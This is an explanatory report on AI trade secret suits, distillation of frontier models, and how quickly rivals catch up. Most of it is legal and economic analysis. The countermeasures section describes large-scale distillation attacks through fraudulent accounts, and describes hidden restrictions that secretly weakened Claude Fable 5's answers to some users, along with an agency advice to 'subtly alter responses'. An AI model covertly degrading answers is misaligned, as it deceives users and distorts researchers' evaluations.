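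### What the law forbids and what it leaves free

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The main federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, allows an owner to sue someone who acquires a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidentiality. The owner can also sue someone who discloses or uses the secret without permission, if that person knew or had reason to know that it was improperly obtained. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under separate provisions, as they did against Ding.

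Unlike a patent, a trade secret gives its owner no exclusive right to an idea. A lab that discovers the same training method through its own experiments can use it freely. So can a lab that works the method out by studying a competitor's product, since the act does not treat reverse engineering as improper means. Frontier labs often pursue similar ideas, so an accused lab can often say that it found a technique by itself.

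A recent appeal made that defense somewhat easier. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* covers a dispute between Comet Technologies and XP Power, which are not AI labs. The trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove that Comet's claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial. Its decision binds the federal courts that hear most disputes between Californian labs.

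The law also lets employees keep using their general skill and experience, but in AI research it is often unclear where these end and trade secrets begin. A researcher who has learned to spot the early signs of a failing training run can use that ability anywhere, while the exact settings that rescued her previous employer's largest run might be a trade secret. Much of what she knows will fall somewhere in between. In a 2020 case in which Apple was the defendant, a California court held that suing former employees for using their own knowledge would amount to a retroactive non-compete agreement, and OpenAI may well cite that ruling against Apple.

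Non-compete agreements, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some period after leaving, are void in California. Since January 2024, the ban has covered agreements signed in other states, employees have been able to sue over violations, and California employers have had to tell staff that any such clauses are unenforceable. California courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets companies in some other states argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the employee is bound to use the company's secrets.

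These rules help explain why xAI could block Li but not the others who left. It could ask a court to restrain someone who had allegedly copied its code, but it had no comparable way to stop an engineer who left with only what he remembered. California doesn't allow a one-year non-compete, so a researcher can start work at a competitor right away. If it did, the field would have caught up with much of what she knew before she could start.

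Trade secret suits are one of the few tools employers have left. According to Mondaq, companies filed 1,552 of them in American federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than the year before and the most since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. That total covers every industry, and it depends on how willing companies are to sue as well as how much theft occurs.

### Proving that a rival used a secret

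If Lin had let xAI's case continue, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used what it received. Evidence of use is usually visible from outside the company. For example, a salesman may take a customer list to a new employer, who soon starts calling those customers. In one software case, the accused company's product had the same odd bugs as the original, which made coincidence hard to believe.

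The nearest precedent in AI involves self-driving cars. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes how WeRide accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware of copying source code and starting a competitor, AllRide. WeRide had no access to AllRide's code, but its expert argued that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities AllRide demonstrated only ten weeks after one of the men left WeRide. Like WeRide, but unlike most competitors, AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front center of the roof, and the expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar there. In 2019 the court granted a preliminary injunction, which restrains a company until the case can be tried.

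A frontier lab would struggle to build a similar argument. AllRide was a new company that suddenly had abilities it had not had time to develop. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each employ many researchers working on the same problems, and they regularly release better models. If one lab's models improve at mathematics three months after it hires someone from another, the new employee's knowledge is one of many possible explanations. A copied file may carry a distinctive bug into the new product, but a training insight explained aloud and programmed from scratch by another team would leave no such trace.

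Beck Reed Riden attributes much of the difficulty to developers not fully understanding how their own models work, and quotes Altman and Amodei admitting this. They are right about the models, but this seems to matter less than the firm suggests. To find out whether a lab trained with a particular method, an investigator would look at its code, experiment logs and messages, all of which people can read. The difficulty is getting access to them, because a company needs some evidence against its rival to reach discovery, and the best evidence is usually in documents it can get only through discovery.

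Courts also increasingly expect a company to identify its secret precisely. A company could describe a data-filtering program precisely enough, but it would have more trouble with a remark that some approach "worked for us in the end", even if the remark saved a competitor months of failed experiments.

### Slow courts and short-lived secrets

xAI's suit against OpenAI lasted about nine months from filing to final dismissal, and all of that time went on whether xAI had alleged enough to proceed. If methods improve 3x a year, nine months of ordinary progress is worth about as much as a 2.3x insight. At 10x a year, it is worth about as much as a 5.6x insight. A trial would have added discovery, expert witnesses and possibly an appeal.

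The criminal case took longer, with just over two years between Ding's final download and his conviction. That is enough time for about 10x of ordinary algorithmic progress at the slower rate and about 120x at the faster one. These rates are a poor guide to how quickly designs for chips and data centers go out of date. But if Ding had taken a training method, a conviction would probably have been worth little to Google, because a rival could have used the method in several models by then.

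An emergency order is the exception. Lin restrained Li on the day of the hearing, soon enough to matter for almost any secret. To get such an order, a company has to notice the theft quickly and know whom to name, and the order works best against someone who still has the files. Once a rival has built a method into its own training, a court can award money or order the rival to stop using it, but can't easily make the rival's engineers forget how it works.

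Lawsuits can deter theft even when they come too late to recover a secret. An engineer who has read about Ding will probably hesitate to upload 2,000 pages, though he may be less wary of answering a question in an interview.

### Leaks that nobody reports

All these cases became public because somebody noticed signs such as copied files or a group of employees leaving together. Conversations are much harder to detect, and a competent intelligence service tries to leave no trace.

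The known cases could give a misleading picture of how often each kind of leak happens. In a hypothetical year, employees copy files to benefit a competitor 10 times and reveal a valuable secret in conversation 200 times. If companies detect half of the copying and one in 200 of the conversations, the public would hear of five file thefts and one leaked conversation, even though leaks by conversation were 20 times as common. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can calculate the total from the known cases.

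The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Musk had been suing OpenAI on other grounds since 2024, and OpenAI called the xAI suit part of a "campaign of harassment". A company less hostile to its competitor might have settled privately or said nothing, especially if suing would have forced it to describe its secrets and admit that its security had failed.

No public case appears to have traced a stolen training insight into a rival's frontier model. The closest thing to an admission was Musk's testimony in another lawsuit that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Distillation uses the product's outputs, though, and does not require a stolen insight.

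Even if stolen insights often ended up in frontier models, there might well be no public case that proved it. Somebody would have to detect the leak, persuade a judge to allow discovery and then find the method in the rival's internal records. xAI named two employees and described the slides, but did not get past the second step.

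## How much can a rival learn by querying a finished model?

A rival can learn from a competitor's model by using it as a customer would, without stolen files or help from former employees. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model, the teacher, discards the bad answers, and trains another model, the student, to imitate the rest.

About ten weeks after OpenAI released o1, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) used its solutions to train another model, as described in *O1 Replication Journey*. They collected olympiad-level mathematics problems and kept those with numerical answers, which are easy to check. The team had a smaller OpenAI model rewrite the existing solutions in longer, more detailed steps, then trained a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on them to teach it the format. They then trained it on tens of thousands of long solutions generated by o1.

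The student solved 13 of 30 problems from the AIME, a hard American high school math competition. The first public version of o1, o1-preview, solved 12. A difference of one problem means little, and the comparison doesn't include Qwen's score before this training, so it is unclear how much of the result came from o1. A sibling model, o1-mini, solved 21, and the paper's label for the student suggests that o1-mini was the actual teacher. Still, a university team roughly matched o1-preview on this test without learning anything OpenAI had kept secret about its training.

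### Probabilities or plain text

Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says Google researchers developed the original version of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). In this strict sense of distillation, the student model learns from the teacher model's full probability distribution.

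A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. Suppose a teacher model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 1%, and spreads the remaining 2% over tens of thousands of other words. A student model that sees only the finished text learns "Canberra", while one that sees all the probabilities also learns which wrong answers are plausible.

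A lab can use the full distribution when it distills its own models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series. Customers generally get text, with at most the probabilities of the few most likely words. So when American labs accuse rivals of distillation, they mean the looser practice of training on a teacher's text. Text carries less information per word than the full distribution. A rival can make up for that by collecting more text and by prompting the teacher to show its reasoning, since a 2,000-word worked solution gives a student far more to imitate than the final number alone.

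### What the student gets

Distillation transfers a model's capabilities but reveals only part of how its developer produced them. For example, a rival could distill a model's skill at fixing software bugs without learning which practice tasks the developer used, how it scored attempts, what kept the training run stable or which experiments failed. When the developer applies the same methods to a larger model, the rival has to start querying again.

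The information a rival does get may still be valuable, because it provides good training data without the rival having to build the pipeline that produced it. The teacher model can also write practice problems for the student model or grade its attempts, which are two of the harder things to supply for reinforcement learning. Toner thinks recreating a competitor's training data this way could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. No court seems to have decided this, and the case would be hard to win because companies are usually free to reverse-engineer a product.

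### How much it helps

Some of the best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 reasoning model into Qwen models of several sizes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on the AIME, an easier set of mathematics problems (MATH), and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
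| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time but has 671 billion in total, so it is much larger than its row suggests. The small students came much closer to R1's score on MATH, the easiest of the three tests, than on the other two. The 7B student reached 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% on the others. The smallest student's GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

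Epoch AI estimates that distillation was worth a several-fold increase in pretraining compute on GPQA and an increase of several orders of magnitude on MATH. The gap between these results suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability. Two broader comparisons suggest a gain of a few times. Olmo 3, a model with an openly documented training process, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of that process, so sixfold is an upper limit on its contribution. OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from larger ones that are plausibly several times their size, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

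Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy and tentatively concludes from it that distillation can bring a several-fold efficiency gain, probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute. A fourfold gain, for example, would shrink a tenfold gap in effective compute to 2.5-fold. It would equal about 15 months of ordinary algorithmic progress at 3x a year, or seven months at 10x a year. That would be a large benefit from a method that requires no spies, but the follower would have to distill a newer teacher model to get a similar benefit for its next model.

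The benefit is also uneven. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls it "very jagged". A lab with no training pipeline for a skill can improve enormously by distilling a little data from the best model in that area, but it may gain much less where its own methods are already good. Distilled models may also be tuned to particular benchmarks, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse than their teachers on tasks that require recalling many facts.

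Copying a teacher's reasoning doesn't remove the need for reinforcement learning either. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model typically has to learn from its own large-scale trial and error, so a follower still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training runs.

Huang and colleagues argue that a student model's abilities can't exceed its teacher's. In practice the limit is probably looser, because a student can learn from several teachers and then improve through its own reinforcement learning. But distillation alone can't provide an ability that no available model has, and a rival can't query a model that its developer uses only in-house.

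### The accusations against Chinese labs

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

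MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot over 3.4 million. DeepSeek made about 150,000, or less than 1%, but its prompts seem to have been closely tied to training. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and could use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

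Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic also used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN asked all three companies for comment. They had not responded publicly when Mint published *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*. DeepSeek had also not commented on a similar accusation that OpenAI sent to a congressional committee earlier that month. Most replies since then have come from officials and commentators. China's Ministry of Commerce later called American claims of this kind "groundless and legally unsound". A former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute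 told the state-run *Global Times* that distillation was a widely used technique and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

The reported number of exchanges used for distillation has risen steeply. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, about 80 times its February figure for the company. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that at the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

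Some of the evidence comes from Chinese developers' own publications. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* draws on more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, including an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Papers like this are strong evidence that the practice is common, but they don't confirm Anthropic's figures or its claims about fake accounts.

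### American labs distill one another too

Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in court on April 30, 2026. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models* reports that he first answered only that AI companies generally do this. He later told the court that using other AIs "to validate your AI" was standard practice, according to TechRound. Validation could mean only testing a model against a competitor's, so the extent of xAI's distillation remains unclear.

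*Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* describes a widespread assumption among tech workers that American labs distill each other's models to keep up. Musk's testimony supports this, but he had an obvious reason to portray xAI's conduct as normal. No other frontier lab appears to have admitted the same. American labs could do a lot of this without fake accounts, since they can usually buy access to one another's products. However, the terms of service generally forbid using the answers to train a competing model.

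### How much of China's progress does it explain?

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The agencies base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it is weak evidence of how much the data improved their models.

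The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Part of the list may refer to later updates of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still falls outside the period the agencies give.

Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but she thought it unlikely that distillation was the sole or even the primary reason they could follow American labs so closely. She said it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building a model but can't be used to steal one wholesale. She considered several other factors at least as important, including innovation by Chinese researchers. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters much the same.

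She also warned in her testimony against focusing on distillation and neglecting other leaks. In 2023 an attacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs.

Toner's view seems better supported than the agencies'. It fits Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold gain, which is large, but a follower would still need good engineers, plenty of chips and its own reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the Chinese labs can settle the question directly, because that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data.

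### What Washington has done

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times). He was more worried that they could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

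The memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American labs and exploring ways to hold distillers accountable, but it imposed no sanctions (The Next Web, *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*). A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorize sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). Export controls offered little help in the meantime because they did not cover unauthorized distillation (Osmonbekov, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, 2026).

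American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, so the two sides would first have to agree on when it becomes theft.

### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

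Labs mostly try to protect the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic calling these transcripts the most valuable data for distillation. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, and Anthropic encrypts Claude's. It also screens requests for attempts to extract the reasoning and bans or limits the accounts responsible.

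On October 12, Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times less reasoning than before (Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). The figure comes from its own evaluations, and it admits that it doesn't know how long the defenses will last. The remainder could still be useful. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut to a collection of that size would leave 10 billion, more than enough for a similar distillation, while a 99% cut would leave 1 billion.

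If distillation is the core of the Chinese labs' strategy, as the agencies claim, their models should fall further behind as American labs restrict access to their own models' reasoning. This is a rough test, and its result would be hard to interpret, because the Chinese labs can keep using data they already have and can query whichever American model is least protected.

These protections also burden honest customers, who can't read the full reasoning to see where an answer went wrong. Reuters reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's screening, which could still mean up to 100,000 wrongly blocked requests in every 100 million legitimate ones. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produces no answer, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Some developers have also had to rewrite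 software that relies on Claude, and Anthropic warns that a stopgap for those who haven't can significantly increase the output they pay for.

Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because distillers had most often used those routes. Students and small companies therefore face more scrutiny, while a determined lab can look for another reseller. The lab can also buy conversations that other people have already had with a model, and the original requests would not stand out because they were ordinary use. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct querying.

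A more aggressive defense is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. Distillers then pay for data that harms their model, but honest users whom the system misidentifies also pay for worse answers. In June 2026, Anthropic apologized for hidden restrictions in its Claude Fable 5 model after researchers objected that secretly weakened answers could distort their evaluations. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the restrictions as a measure against distillation. But Anthropic said in its launch statement, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, that they applied to people using Claude to develop competing models and that its distillation measures were visible. Anthropic now openly routes suspected distillation requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless advised American labs to "subtly alter responses" to suspected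 distillers.

A lab can also restrict a model to selected customers or keep it in-house. This protects the model's abilities better than any filter, but other people can't use the model and the lab loses the revenue they would have brought in. Toner warns that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive. Restricting access seems particularly likely to do so if a Chinese rival offers a slightly weaker model to anyone who wants it.

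## How quickly do rivals catch up after a breakthrough?

In the best-documented cases, rivals matched or nearly matched an AI breakthrough within four months to two years. The lag is the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. A leak can shorten the lag, but some of the work takes just as long even with a stolen method.

### Where the time goes

To match a competitor's new method, a lab first has to notice that the competitor has one. It then has to work out the method, write its own version, test it on small models, train a full-sized model and release it. Epoch AI uses three months as a rough figure for the training run.

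The example in the table below assumes that the training run takes three months, and the follower's other durations are invented. The leader holds its finished model for four months before releasing it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, allow a similar gap of 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable.

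| Step | No leak | Theft on the day of the leader's release | Theft on the day the leader finishes training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the leader's release | 4 months | 4 months | 0 |
| Noticing | 0.5 months | 0 | 0 |
| Working out and rewriting the method | 2 months | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Testing at small scale | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Training run | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
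| Preparing the release | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Total | 13 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Lag behind the leader's release | 9 months | 6 months | 2 months |

A rival that steals the recipe on release day cuts its lag from nine months to six. Training and release take four and a half of those six months, and the recipe doesn't shorten either. Stealing it four months earlier cuts the lag to two months, so in this example the timing of the theft matters more than all the engineering work it saves. The head start could be even longer, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

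If methods improve 3x a year, saving three months is worth about as much as a 1.3x insight, and saving seven months is worth about 1.9x. At 10x a year, the figures are 1.8x and 3.8x.

A recipe might save the follower from repeating a training run, though it can't make a run faster. Suppose that one run in three fails without the recipe and one in ten fails with it, and that the lab notices a failure only at the end of the run. The lab would need 1.5 runs on average without the recipe and 1.1 with it, a difference of about five weeks. Labs usually spot a failing run sooner, so the real saving would be smaller.

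The three-month figure also doesn't apply to every insight. A lab can add reasoning training to a base model it already has, but it has to repeat pretraining to use an improvement to pretraining itself.

Rivals who copy a breakthrough probably still need to run small-scale tests. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can study everything the leaders release. Some of those experiments presumably test their own ideas, but such a large share of compute would be hard to explain if copying removed the need for testing.

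### GPT-3, when the method was public

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, along with a paper describing how it built the model. Ben Cottier traced what other developers did next in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part, so GPT-3 gives some idea of how long rivals take to catch up when they don't need to steal the method.

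Within seven months of GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, which Cottier considers the only successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 up to that point. He counted a model as a replication only if the developer trained it from scratch with an identical architecture and it came within 2% of the original's performance on the same benchmarks. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, had tried to replicate GPT-3 without success.

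Cottier thinks the main obstacle for most developers was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people who had trained models of this size. He estimates that a team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more. Data was cheap by comparison, and most of the necessary insights were public.

Meta also gained a lot by being late. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, while Meta spent about $6 million on OPT-175B. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11. By 2022, Meta could use better public software and chips that were up to six times as efficient. A company that doesn't need to be first may wait for such savings, so a two-year lag doesn't necessarily mean that it struggled for two years to catch up.

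DeepMind and Google's other AI teams, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. Not knowing this was the main thing delaying them until OpenAI's announcement. A spy at OpenAI could have told DeepMind the same thing months earlier in a couple of sentences.

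Publication dates can be misleading. DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 but published its paper a year later, so comparing the publication dates of the GPT-3 and Gopher papers gives a lag of 18 months instead of seven. Cottier estimates that DeepMind delayed its paper by nine months and OpenAI delayed GPT-3's by four, in both cases partly because they were wary of giving many people access to a powerful model.

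### AlphaFold 2, when rivals had only an outline

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, while DeepMind was still keeping the details to itself, which makes this a useful case even though AlphaFold 2 is not a language model.

According to Epoch AI, the academics who built RoseTTAFold had only a partial description of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had disclosed that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's structure directly from a set of related protein sequences, and that it used attention, the transformer's central mechanism, and a special component for handling three-dimensional shapes. The academics did not know the exact architecture, the formulas that scored the system's errors during training, or DeepMind's other training innovations. They published RoseTTAFold on July 15, 2021, about seven months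 after DeepMind had presented AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its paper with the missing details the same day.

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. On proteins from CASP14, a structure prediction competition, its predicted structures scored an average of 80.3 for how well they fit the real ones, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, which might account for part of the difference.

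Training RoseTTAFold took four weeks, about an eighth of the seven months. Most of the rest presumably went into developing and testing the method, work that DeepMind's full recipe would have shortened. OpenAI had already published GPT-3's recipe, so stealing it would have saved Meta very little time.

### o1 and the reasoning models that followed

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and kept most of the training method secret. Four other developers still had their own reasoning models within about six and a half months. The table uses dates and scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025. The scores are from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

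| Model | Developer | First announced | Time after o1-preview | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | | 134.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 5, 2024 | 2.8 months | 140.6 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 4.3 months | 139.6 |
| Grok 3 mini | xAI | February 19, 2025 | 5.3 months | 140.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 5.4 months | 139.1 |
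| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 25, 2025 | 6.4 months | 146.1 |

The scores for R1, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are for slightly later versions than their developers first announced, so they make the followers look slightly better. R1's score is for an update from May 2025. On a different set of tests, Cloutier and colleagues found that the original R1 was still 12.1 points behind on a 100-point scale. The May update closed that gap eight and a half months after o1-preview. R1's lag can therefore be counted as four months or more than eight, depending on how closely a follower has to match the leader.

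DeepSeek seems to have used much less compute to train R1 than OpenAI used to train o1. Epoch AI puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and o1's at about 4 × 10²⁵, but it calls the o1 figure speculative. For that figure, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the additional training took little compute.

Epoch AI also reports a rumor, which it finds believable, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Turning a working lab version into a product takes much longer. Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet 165 days after o1-preview, so if the rumor is right, reimplementation took less than a tenth of the lag. In that case, Anthropic would have gained little from stealing the recipe on the day of the announcement, but a theft several months earlier could have helped it much more.

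Epoch AI suggests that such quick responses may come from a "four minute mile" effect. The name refers to the several athletes who ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

### How far behind are followers now?

Most recent estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and counted the days since the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than it.

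The estimated lag for open models depends heavily on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark data to see how much the scores might vary, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When it instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

The estimated lag in hacking ability is similar or somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on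 the network attacks because it has fewer of them.

*Open-weight models*, a running list of Epoch AI's findings, has two newer estimates. In October 2026, it put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability. A month earlier, it reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, 3.4 months, based on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a version of GPT that OpenAI had released that much earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

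A follower can lag the leader by only a short time and still have a large capability gap to close. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, so a follower only a few months behind could suddenly look much weaker. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when Z.ai released it, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

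The real lags may also be longer than public benchmarks indicate. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would stretch Epoch AI's estimate of four months to seven or eight months. The comparison isn't entirely fair to open models, though, because testers often run them through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve degraded versions.

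The average lag also depends on how often the follower releases a model. If a developer releases a model every six months, and each is three months behind the frontier on the day it comes out, the lag grows to nine months just before the next release and averages six. If the developer released small updates every month instead, the average would fall to three and a half months, even though nobody at the company had learned anything sooner.

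None of these figures covers the lag between the leading closed labs, which is probably the most relevant one for leaks among frontier developers. That lag seems too small to measure this way. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day, February 5, scored 155.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the scores don't show which of the three was best or how many weeks ahead it was.

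### Is catching up getting faster?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A frontier lab makes a research advance, builds a much better product and pulls ahead. Other developers then work out what it did and catch up, until another advance restarts the cycle. Cloutier and colleagues identify three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools.

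They also claim that open developers take half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and Moonshot took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5, the model they use to mark the start of the agent era. If the halving also held earlier, open developers would have taken about 17 months to catch up in the first era, when they were trying to match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

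The evidence that rivals repeatedly catch up is more convincing than the evidence that the time they take has halved. The halving is based on only three data points, one per era, and the last depends on choosing Opus 4.5 as the starting point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and did better on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The leaders had also released newer models by the time the followers caught up. When DeepSeek matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 had been on sale for over a month.

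Catch-up times may have shortened partly because each new model is a smaller improvement on the last. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that frontier labs released a model every 213 days on average in the first era and that OpenAI and Anthropic released one every 51 days in the third. A smaller improvement should be easier for a follower to match.

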